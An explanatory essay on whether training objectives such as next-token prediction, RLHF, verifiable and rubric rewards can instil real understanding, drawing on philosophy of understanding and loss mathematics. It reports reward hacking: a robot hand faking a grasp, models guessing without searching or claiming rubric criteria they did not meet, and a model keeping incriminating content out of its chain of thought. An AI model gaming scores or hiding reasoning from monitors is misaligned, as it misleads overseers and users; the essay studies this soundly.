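# Whether training objectives can reward understanding or only its appearance

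## Training objectives and two senses of understanding

A training objective is the quantity that developers try to raise or lower when they train an AI model, such as how well the model predicts text or how often its answers pass a check. Developers usually want the model to understand mathematics, or the person typing, and they want its explanations to leave people understanding more than before. No objective in common use measures either kind of understanding directly. Each measures something that tends to accompany understanding but can also occur without it.

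OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early method for training simulated robots without writing down the goal. A person watched two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the one closer to what they wanted. The software used many such choices to fit a reward function, a rule that scores any stretch of behaviour and gives higher scores to behaviour people would probably approve of. It then trained the robot's controller to get higher scores. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make, and about 70 hours of practice.

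Another robot was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to the judges to be holding it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so the judges could estimate depth.

Some of the movements the controller tried looked like grasping in a flat picture. Those movements received higher scores, so training made them more frequent. This could happen without the controller intending to fool anyone. The training method was itself meant to solve a very similar problem. The research paper behind the post, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple formula for success, but the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. Human judgement solved that problem but introduced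 another, because what a judge could make out might differ from what had happened.

### Models, losses and rewards

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. What the function computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Training software sets the parameters automatically. It scores what the model has produced, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the score, and makes those changes. Training consists of a great many of these parameter updates.

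A loss is a score that training lowers. It suits cases where the right output is available and software can compare the model's output with it. A reward is a score that training raises, and it suits cases where nobody can supply the right output but a person or program can grade an attempt. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a cycle in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, each response receives a number, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

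Lambert (2026), in the *RLHF Book*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns the heater on or off. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because that earns more reward. The reward depends on the room's temperature, not on why the heater goes on. If every day were alike, a policy that followed the clock could earn as much as one that responded to the cold, and their rewards would differ only when the weather changed.

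### Where each score comes from

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns next-token prediction, the task of predicting each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Its predictions are scored with the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed and is lower when that probability is higher. The model gets no credit for giving probability to a synonym that would have worked as well, and a good prediction counts the same whether it came from knowledge of the subject or from a familiar phrase.

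Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text and has little tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with other officeholders, dated news items and calendar trivia, as a web page might. Developers therefore continue training with the same kind of loss on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 405B, a conversational model that has had this and further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

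Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the next stage in what became the standard order. It applies the method of the robot experiment to text. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against its predictions. People still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the company engages crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection". The score depends on the text of the response and on whatever the raters tended to notice in such texts, so a false statement that no rater would catch lowers it little or not at all. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying, which sounds wise, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds foolish, because a reward function can only respond to lies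 that something detects.

Lambert calls the reward model's output a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without raising the quantity it stands for, and the robot hand is a classic example.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* names RLHF as the field's main focus in 2022 and RLVR as its focus in 2025, with pre-training still the foundation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of that year and observed that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans. The models typically write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before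 they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning trains the company's reasoning models to think at length before responding, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess receive the same reward. A process reward instead gives credit for intermediate steps. A person or a program has to judge those steps, and Clay and colleagues used a language model for this in their experiments.

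Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers increasingly use rubric rewards, in which a judge, usually another language model, scores a response against a written list of criteria. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the method as fast becoming the default for open-ended tasks, and notes that it reduces a judgement on many criteria to one number. That number is also only as reliable as the judge, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats as a drawback of leaving checkable domains. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a failure similar to the robot hand's, in which one model trained on rubric rewards for science questions increasingly earned high scores by claiming to have met the criteria without providing the content they called for.

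### One recipe, stage by stage

The developers of the leading models publish rather little about how they combine these scores, but Amazon's researchers have published more. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they took a public base model with 106 billion parameters through eight further stages, and documents the source of the score in each. The table lists the stages in order.

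| Stage | Source of the score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Responses in 17 public datasets, some of them written by other models | Probability given to each token of the example responses |
| Reasoning | A deterministic checking program | The answer |
| Coding | Up to 50 tests per problem | Whether the last block of code passes all of them |
| Instruction following | Checking programs and a judge model | Whether the response meets every listed requirement |
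| General tool use | A checking program | The state of a database when the task ends |
| Software work | The task's own tests | The state of the machine when the task ends |
| Web search | A judge model with the reference answer | The final answer, with adjustments for how many tool calls succeeded or were malformed |
| RLHF | A public reward model | The response, with a penalty for excess length |

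Chang and colleagues use RLHF last, after the checkable rewards, so training does not have to follow the historical order. They start with the scores that are hardest to game and end with the one that is easiest to game, to give the policy less time to learn to exploit it. They write that a higher score from the reward model "does not always correspond to a better response".

The search stage shows how hard it can be to specify even a modest goal, in this case that the model should look things up. An early version of the reward included a small bonus for putting an answer in the required format, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only if the model had made at least two successful tool calls. This condition ensures that the calls ran, but not that the answer depends on what they returned. Chang and colleagues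 acknowledge that a model could still recite a memorised answer after a couple of searches it ignored. They look for such cases by reading transcripts, because the reward cannot detect them.

Their instruction-following stage had a milder version of the problem. Responses became shorter over training when the rubric covered only what a response must contain. After the team added optional items, around ten criteria per task, the model began to write long, repetitive responses to touch on as many of them as possible.

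### The model's understanding and the reader's

People who ask whether training produces understanding may mean the model's own understanding of a subject, a person or a request, or they may mean the understanding a person gains from what the model writes. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose an engineer asks a model how to stop a footbridge from swaying. The model works out from the plans that the rhythm of people's steps matches a natural frequency of the deck. It would also give the right answer for a heavier deck, a longer span or a crowd of runners, so on most accounts it has understood the bridge. But it replies only with the weight of a damper and where to bolt it. The damper stops the swaying, but the engineer learns nothing about the cause.

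Suppose a pupil asks a model why winter is cold, and the model reproduces a memorised textbook passage about the tilt of the Earth's axis. The pupil thinks it over and works out for himself why Australians have Christmas in summer, so the output has helped him understand something. But when asked about the seasons on a planet with no tilt, the model produces the same passage again. Its output can help a reader understand the seasons even if the model doesn't understand them, just as a printed textbook can.

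A model can also lack both kinds of understanding and still appear to have them. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil and a candle before settling on the correct answer, a coffee bean. A model that answered without a chain of thought said "sugar cube" and gave a numbered explanation of each line, including that sugar is white but appears dark once it is in coffee. It added a cheerful remark about how nicely everything fitted, and a rater in a hurry might well have approved the wrong answer.

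The same difficulty arises with understanding a person. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day, one brusque, the other sympathetic and full of sensible advice. The sympathetic reply might come from a model that has worked out what this person needs and would answer quite differently if the slides did not exist yet. It might equally come from a model that learned to sound warm because its raters liked warmth, and one reply is not enough to tell which.

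The two kinds of understanding require different tests. Changing the bridge tests whether the model understands it, but testing whether the pupil understands winter requires questioning the pupil some time later, without the model's text at hand. None of the eight scores in Amazon's recipe includes a test of this second kind. Human preference comes closest, but it measures which response someone liked while reading it.

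Training can score more than a model's finished outputs. A judge can grade the chain of thought, and researchers can inspect a network's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it runs. Anthropic has monitored activations on a large scale over transcripts from reinforcement learning, though monitoring them is different from rewarding them. Neither the chain of thought nor the activations clearly show how a model reached its answer, because activations need interpretation and a model can shape the text of its chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better able to control its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information there.

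Understanding, as most people think of it, is in whatever produces the outputs or in the mind of the person who reads them. Training on outputs could still produce it. Once white lines were added to the picture, a robot hand in front of the camera no longer looked as if it were grasping the object, and the easiest way left to appear to grasp it was presumably to do so. Similarly, a model that predicts text or solves equations could learn to understand the subject if that is the easiest way to score well. Whether it is depends on the objective and on what else would earn the same score.

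## What would count as understanding

Whether a model can earn a score without understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think a long and varied enough exam would settle whether a system understands. Others think somebody would have to look inside the system. On one famous account, running a computer program is never enough for understanding.

Most accounts start from the difference between understanding and knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, and still know very little about why it rains or what rain is. Understanding usually takes more effort, and it concerns how things are connected more than single facts.

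### Grasping how things depend on one another

The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections among pieces of information about it. A student could memorise every date and battle of a war without grasping those connections.

In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Stephen Grimm (2014) argues that people primarily understand the causal relationships that actually hold between things in the world, rather than a set of propositions. He pictures the grasp of these relationships as a map of variables joined by arrows. For a swaying footbridge, arrows would run from the deck's weight and stiffness to its natural frequency, and from that frequency and the rhythm of people's steps to the size of the sway. To understand the bridge, someone must not only agree that the map is correct but also be able to anticipate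 what happens when one variable changes, including when nothing else does. For example, they would expect a heavier deck to have a lower natural frequency and a repainted handrail to make no difference.

Kvanvig gives the hard case of a reader whose history book is full of falsehoods about the Comanche and the Southern Plains, but whose dyslexia happens to turn every one of them into a truth. The reader ends up with an accurate grasp of how the events are connected, and Kvanvig thinks he understands them even though he got there by luck. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can prevent understanding just as it prevents knowledge.

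The two philosophers would presumably also disagree about a neural network that reached the right map by a fluke of training. Nobody could settle this by examining the finished network, because a lucky network and a properly trained one could have identical parameters. Kvanvig's standard is therefore easier to base a score on.

### Abilities

If people show that they grasp a connection by what they can do with it, perhaps understanding is just that ability. Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of cognitive control. Suppose someone accepts, on a friend's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. She may see only vaguely how the reason supports the conclusion. On Hills's account, she understands once she can use that relationship, for example to draw new conclusions or construct her own explanation.

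Henk de Regt applies a similar test to science. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* reports that de Regt asks whether a scientist can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences, often by making good rough predictions without exact calculation. A car mechanic who understands engines can likewise make sense of one she has never seen.

De Regt also separates understanding from the feeling of it, and argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A scientist may understand a theory without any sudden sense of insight, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly wrong. A rater who likes an explanation may be reporting only the feeling of understanding.

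In *Understanding*, Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding involves such abilities but denies that they distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. Even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability to respond to changed conditions, since a driver who would see red whatever the light's colour does not know that it is red. If Sullivan is right, a test of understanding may differ from a test of knowledge mainly in how many changed cases it includes.

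Ned Block raises a more serious difficulty in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. He makes the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, makes the second's reply against the first, and continues this way to the end. His moves don't show whether he understands chess. A defender of the ability account can answer that the ability was never his, since he would lose it if either opponent left the room, but this answer doesn't carry over to Block's main example, which has no opponents to copy.

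### Block's lookup machine

Block argues against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His version of the definition leaves out the judge, because people are easy to fool, and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". By intelligence he means roughly having thought or reason, and his argument applies equally well to understanding.

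Block then imagines a team of programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the questioner's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

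1. If understanding is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with that capacity understands.
2. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a complete list of the sensible ones is possible in principle.
3. A machine that searches such a list has the capacity.
4. The machine understands nothing, because its programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began.
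5. So understanding is more than the capacity to reply sensibly. It depends partly on how the replies come about.

A determined behaviourist has to reject step 4 and say that the machine does understand, which few people will want to do. Block observes that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and deserves the credit. But he says a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though engineers had built it.

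He also does not require a system to work the way people do. He thinks it would be chauvinist to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their psychology differed from ours. He says only that the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and admits he cannot say much about what that richness is. The argument rules out one way of producing good answers as sufficient for intelligence, but does not identify any way that would be sufficient.

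An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody had a full account of life to replace it. That seems right as a reply to a definition, but developers train models on real computers, where the size of the machine's table matters a great deal.

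### Limits on memory and unseen questions

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) accepts that Block is right in principle and asks how much he would need to add to the definition to exclude the lookup machine. He proposes a limit on storage, so that a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

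Shieber argues that a conversation can check this condition, even though it seems to concern the inside of the machine. He uses an idea from theoretical computer science called an interactive proof, in which one party asks another a series of randomly chosen questions and becomes convinced of a claim, with a small and calculable chance of error.

He first shows that random questions can establish a general capacity. Suppose a system would reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and the examiner passes it only if it does so in more than three quarters of those she tries. Its chance of passing falls exponentially as she tries more conversations, to about one in 10²⁷ after a thousand.

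A table needs an entry for every way the conversation might go, so each extra bit of information in the conversation doubles the number of entries. A memory of N bits can therefore cover only about log₂ N bits of conversation. Shieber takes an estimate of how much information the universe could hold, 10¹²⁰ bits, and generously raises it to 10²⁰⁰. Even that would cover only about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the table would run out after some 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech.

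In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) allows for the time signals take to cross such an enormous store, which lowers the limit on how long a memorizing machine could pass a Turing test to about 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the machine could pass for 5.6 seconds.

A test of understanding has to use questions that are new to the system and drawn from a set too large to store. If the examiner always uses the same thousand questions, Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table, needs only a thousand entries. This is a practical worry for training, because a training set is a fixed collection of examples, and a model that had memorised all of them would get a perfect score on it.

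Shieber's calculation also excludes only machines that store their answers. A system might instead rely on a small set of tricks, which take up little room. Block describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, which needed about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing the word "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine such tricks with a fairly small lookup table.

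Random questions will expose a trick that often fails, but a thousand of them could easily miss one that fails once in ten thousand cases. Questions chosen to test for a suspected trick work better. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes how BERT, an early language model, did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow arguments. Its performance fell to chance when researchers added versions of the items with one part negated, so that certain words no longer predicted the answers.

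### Compression

Shieber's argument used limits on memory to catch cheats, whereas Wilkenfeld makes compactness part of understanding itself. By his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more of the useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. She needs both the representation and a process for generating the information from it.

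His example is a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole logic proof to write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial line, he could not have continued. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and can rebuild the rest. The student might well recite more in the exam, but the logician can work out far more from what she remembers.

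To measure economy Wilkenfeld borrows the idea of minimum description length from statistics. Let H be a hypothesis about how some data are structured and D the data themselves. The quantity to minimise is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one still has to write down to recover the data once the hypothesis is available. For a long string of alternating zeros and ones, the hypothesis "it alternates, starting with zero" is short and leaves almost nothing to add. For a string with no pattern, no hypothesis helps, and one has to store the whole thing.

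Wilkenfeld's account has some trouble with a set of 22 measurements scattered around a simple curve. A quadratic captures the trend but misses each point by a little, so recovering the exact data also requires storing 22 errors. A tenth-degree polynomial follows the points more closely, mostly by fitting the noise. Wilkenfeld concedes that, on his definition, the polynomial gives more understanding of those 22 points, though not of any others. The quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, because it is more accurate about points nobody has measured yet. As with the lookup table, which one gives more understanding depends on whether the question includes new cases.

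He restricts the account to the kinds of compression that people can use. A computer might encode a proof efficiently by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but he does not think that knowing this method would help a person understand the proof better. Applying his account to language models therefore extends it beyond the cases he covers.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan "understanding is compression" and explains why language models have made it topical. Any model that predicts text can be used to compress it, and any compressor can be used to predict, so training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text. But the paper warns that "not every compression is like Kepler's". Kepler's laws replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few relationships that hold for other planets too. A zip file of the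 same tables would also be shorter, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how planets move.

*Compressing Graphs* tries to address this kind of difficulty by combining Wilkenfeld's idea with Grimm's. On that model, the content of understanding must be a compressible graph of connections. A zip file would presumably fail to count as understanding because it lacks the right connections, and the memorised proof would fail because it was never compressed.

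### The Chinese room

The accounts so far imply that a system can understand a subject wherever its information comes from, if it has the right connections, abilities or economy. Another tradition concerns how words come to be about anything.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. One of these programs could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

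Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. When people outside pass him Chinese symbols, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying each one only by its shape. He does not know that the symbols he receives are questions about a story, or that the ones he returns are excellent answers.

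1. Suppose that running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese.
2. By following the rules, Searle runs that program, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough, whatever the program is.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, concerns step 3. According to this reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper he works on, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

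Searle's critics can say that part of him now understands Chinese even though the part that speaks English does not. He objects that their only reason to believe in this second understander is that it gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough for understanding. That is fair, but his own argument has a similar gap. He infers that nothing within him understands Chinese because he doesn't, and anyone who takes the systems reply seriously will not accept that inference. The thought experiment mostly clarifies a disagreement that people already had.

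Searle's argument, if it succeeds, establishes much more than Block's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle means to refute the whole view that mental states are what they are because of their causal roles. Training changes a model's parameters, so on his account it only replaces one program with another, and no choice of objective could make the program sufficient for understanding. Block's argument leaves open the possibility that training could find the right sort of program.

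### The octopus

Bender and Koller make a narrower claim, about what a system can learn from text alone. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intent a speaker might use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open.

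Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will respond to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. A finds the reply meaningful because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help her.

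1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone carry too little information to recover the relation.
4. So such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Critics usually attack step 3 by separating reference from the rest of meaning. Reference links the word "coconut" to coconuts, and perhaps the octopus has no way to learn that link. But much of what people know about coconuts consists of relations they can put into words, such as that coconuts are hard, at least about the size of a fist, and heavy enough to hurt if they hit you. A reader who has never seen one can learn all this from books and use it to improve a catapult. Bender and Koller grant that text reveals which words have similar meanings, but consider this only a weak reflection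 of meaning.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. They asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about sticks and bears. This counts against the prediction, at least for systems whose training began with text, but it need not count against their definition. They had already suggested that if a model trained only on text in two separate languages became good at translating between them, one possible conclusion would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they treated every success that way, no behaviour could count as evidence against their argument.

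Bender and Koller concede more at step 2, where they say that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also say that the tests programmers write for their own code would partly show what the code does, if the learner could interpret them. The coding stage of Amazon's recipe provides a closer connection to what code does, because the reward comes from running the model's programs. So the octopus argument applies to pre-training on plain text, but it has little bearing on models that have gone through the later stages.

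### Which accounts a score could satisfy

For each account of understanding, the table shows whether a perfect score would guarantee it, assuming a developer could design any score she liked. "Limited memory" means the system faces unseen questions from a space far too large for it to store the answers.

| Understanding is | Behaviour alone | Behaviour under limited memory | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
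| Grasping dependences | No. A table can hold the answer for every changed case | Nearly. Compact tricks remain possible | Yes, if the right map is there and produces the answers |
| Having abilities | Yes, if the score covers every case, but then the lookup machine understands | Yes, with a small chance of error | Only as evidence of the abilities |
| Compression, for Wilkenfeld | No. A long list and a short rule can give the same answers | Yes, if the limit is tight and the answers are accurate and useful | Yes, if someone can measure how much storage the answers need |
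| Meaning, for Bender and Koller | Only if the questions require connecting words with things | The same. Less memory does not supply the connection | Not without checking what the states correspond to outside the system |
| What Searle has in English and lacks in Chinese | No | No | No, if the states are those of a program |

The entries under behaviour assume that the score covers every possible question, or a fair random sample of them. Real training scores cover whatever examples the developers could collect, and the model may later be given quite different kinds of questions. The last column assumes that researchers can read a network's internal states, which so far they can do only partly. Grimm would also require that the system did not get its map by luck, a condition that no column includes.

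The middle column is the useful one for most of these accounts, though it would not persuade Searle. Readers can use it without agreeing on what happens inside a network, and it replaces a philosophical question with one about how large the memory is and which questions are chosen.

### The dispute over language models

Discussions of language models have often started from opposite ends of this table. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Sean Trott calls one starting point "axiomatic rejection", the view that a system trained only on text is by nature unable to understand, and gives Bender and Koller as a clear example. He calls the other the "duck test", the view that a model understands if it behaves as though it does. Trott thinks both have surprisingly radical consequences. The duck test implies that the lookup machine understands, while axiomatic rejection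 implies that a perfect speaker could understand nothing.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the argument in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Philosophers of understanding still cite the survey, as *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) does alongside work on knowledge and explanation. But the survey came out before developers began training models to reason at length, so it is now more useful as a record of the earlier dispute than as a guide to current systems.

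Some more recent work looks inside the models instead of choosing between the two starting points. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) begins with definitions like Kvanvig's and Grimm's, on which understanding means seeing how things are connected, and examines which mechanisms in a network could do this. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model may have conceptual understanding, connect its concepts into a representation of the current state of the world, or bring scattered facts under a general principle. A model could have one of these for a given subject without the others, so there need not be a single answer to whether it understands the subject.

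In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), the journalist John Pavlus asks what to make of reasoning models. He recalls that Apple researchers had called the models' reasoning an illusion, subject to "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Soon afterwards, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

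Searle could accept all of these results and still deny that the model understands. On the ability accounts, they are considerable evidence of understanding, because a model can't look up the solution to an open problem in a table. Hills or de Regt would still want to know whether the model could explain why its solution works, and what it would do if one of the assumptions changed.

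## What next-token prediction scores

Pre-training scores a model only by its cross-entropy loss, and the model that would do best on this loss is a perfect forecaster of what people write. It would contain a great deal of information about the world, since people write about the world, but it would also contain their mistakes and repeat them at the rate they occur in people's writing.

### The loss and its minimum

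Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the software looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The software does this for every token in the text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities to get the loss. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one half adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one in a hundred adds 4.6.

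Suppose that after a given stretch of text, writers continue with token y a fraction p(y) of the time, and the model gives that token the probability q(y). The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data. It measures how much writers differ in what they put next, and it doesn't depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' proportions. It is never negative because ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. Substituting q(y)/p(y) for z shows that the divergence is at least Σ p(y) − Σ q(y), which cannot be below zero, and that it is zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every token.

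The loss is minimised only when the model's forecast matches the proportions in which writers actually continue the text. Neither part of the sum measures whether a continuation is true or how the model arrived at its probabilities.

Suppose that 90% of writers complete "17 × 24 =" with the correct answer, 408, and 10% mistakenly write 418. The table gives the expected loss for several forecasts a model might make.

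| Probability on 408 | Probability on 418 | Expected loss (nats) | Divergence from the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.362 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

A model that assigns 0.99 to the correct answer, 408, scores worse than one that assigns the mistake a probability twice its actual rate. A model that assigns 408 a probability of 1 scores worst, because one writer in ten wrote something to which it gave zero probability. Someone who wanted correct arithmetic would rank these forecasts quite differently.

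If a model reached the lowest possible loss and software sampled from its probabilities, the output would be 418 one time in ten. Software can avoid this by always choosing the most likely token, but that works only where most writers are right.

In real text, the context often reveals who is writing, which the example leaves out. Suppose half of these sums come from textbooks that contain no mistakes, and half from pupils who write 418 one time in five. Overall, 90% of the answers are still correct. A model that can't distinguish textbooks from homework cannot get its average loss below 0.325. A model that can distinguish them can reach a loss of zero on the textbooks and 0.500 on the homework, for an average of 0.250. The loss therefore rewards predicting when people make mistakes. It also rewards working out the correct answer, because what most people write after an equals sign depends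 on it.

Nobody knows the entropy of English or computer code precisely, so a loss of 0.9 doesn't by itself show how far a model is from the best possible one. But when two models are compared on the same text, the entropy cancels, and the difference in their losses equals the difference in their divergences. Cao and Vempala (2025) use this fact in their proofs in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

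### Prediction as one-step reinforcement learning

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual update for next-token prediction, which reduces a loss, is also a reinforcement learning update with a particular reward.

Many reinforcement learning methods use a policy gradient. The policy π produces an action a, which receives a reward r(a). The update moves the parameters in the direction that makes the action more probable, written ∇ ln π(a), by an amount proportional to the reward. On average over the policy's own actions, the update is

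Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a).

Now treat the choice of a single token as a complete episode. If x is the token that actually came next, lowering the cross-entropy loss means moving the parameters along ∇ ln π(x). The policy gradient gives exactly this if the reward is

r(a) = 1/π(a) when a is x, and 0 for every other token.

All the terms of the sum but one then vanish, and in the remaining term π(x) cancels 1/π(x). The actual next token earns a reward of 100 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, and a reward of 2 if the model gave it a probability of one half. The other tokens receive no penalty. Their probabilities fall only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

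In the multiplication example, the average reward for a token across writers is the share of writers who chose it divided by the model's probability for it. For the model that puts 0.99 on 408, the average reward is 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, for the correct answer, 408, and 0.1/0.01, or 10, for the wrong answer, 418. Training therefore moves probability towards 418 until the model puts 0.9 on 408 and 0.1 on 418. Both answers then have an average reward of 1, and a shift in either direction would gain nothing. If a program checked the arithmetic instead, giving a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for 418, the same update rule would move all the probability to 408.

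A checker's fixed reward also gives weak updates on average when the correct answer is improbable, a problem the 1/π reward does not have. A policy that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 will produce it and be rewarded about once in a hundred attempts, so its average update is a hundred times weaker than the one from prediction. Prediction can teach a model to produce text it would almost never have come up with, because somebody else has already written it. This is presumably one reason developers pre-train first.

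The comparison holds for each update but is misleading for training as a whole. The reward 1/π(a) changes whenever the policy does, and its expected value is always 1, however good the model is. Training therefore doesn't increase this reward, so a base model isn't an agent that has learned to collect it.

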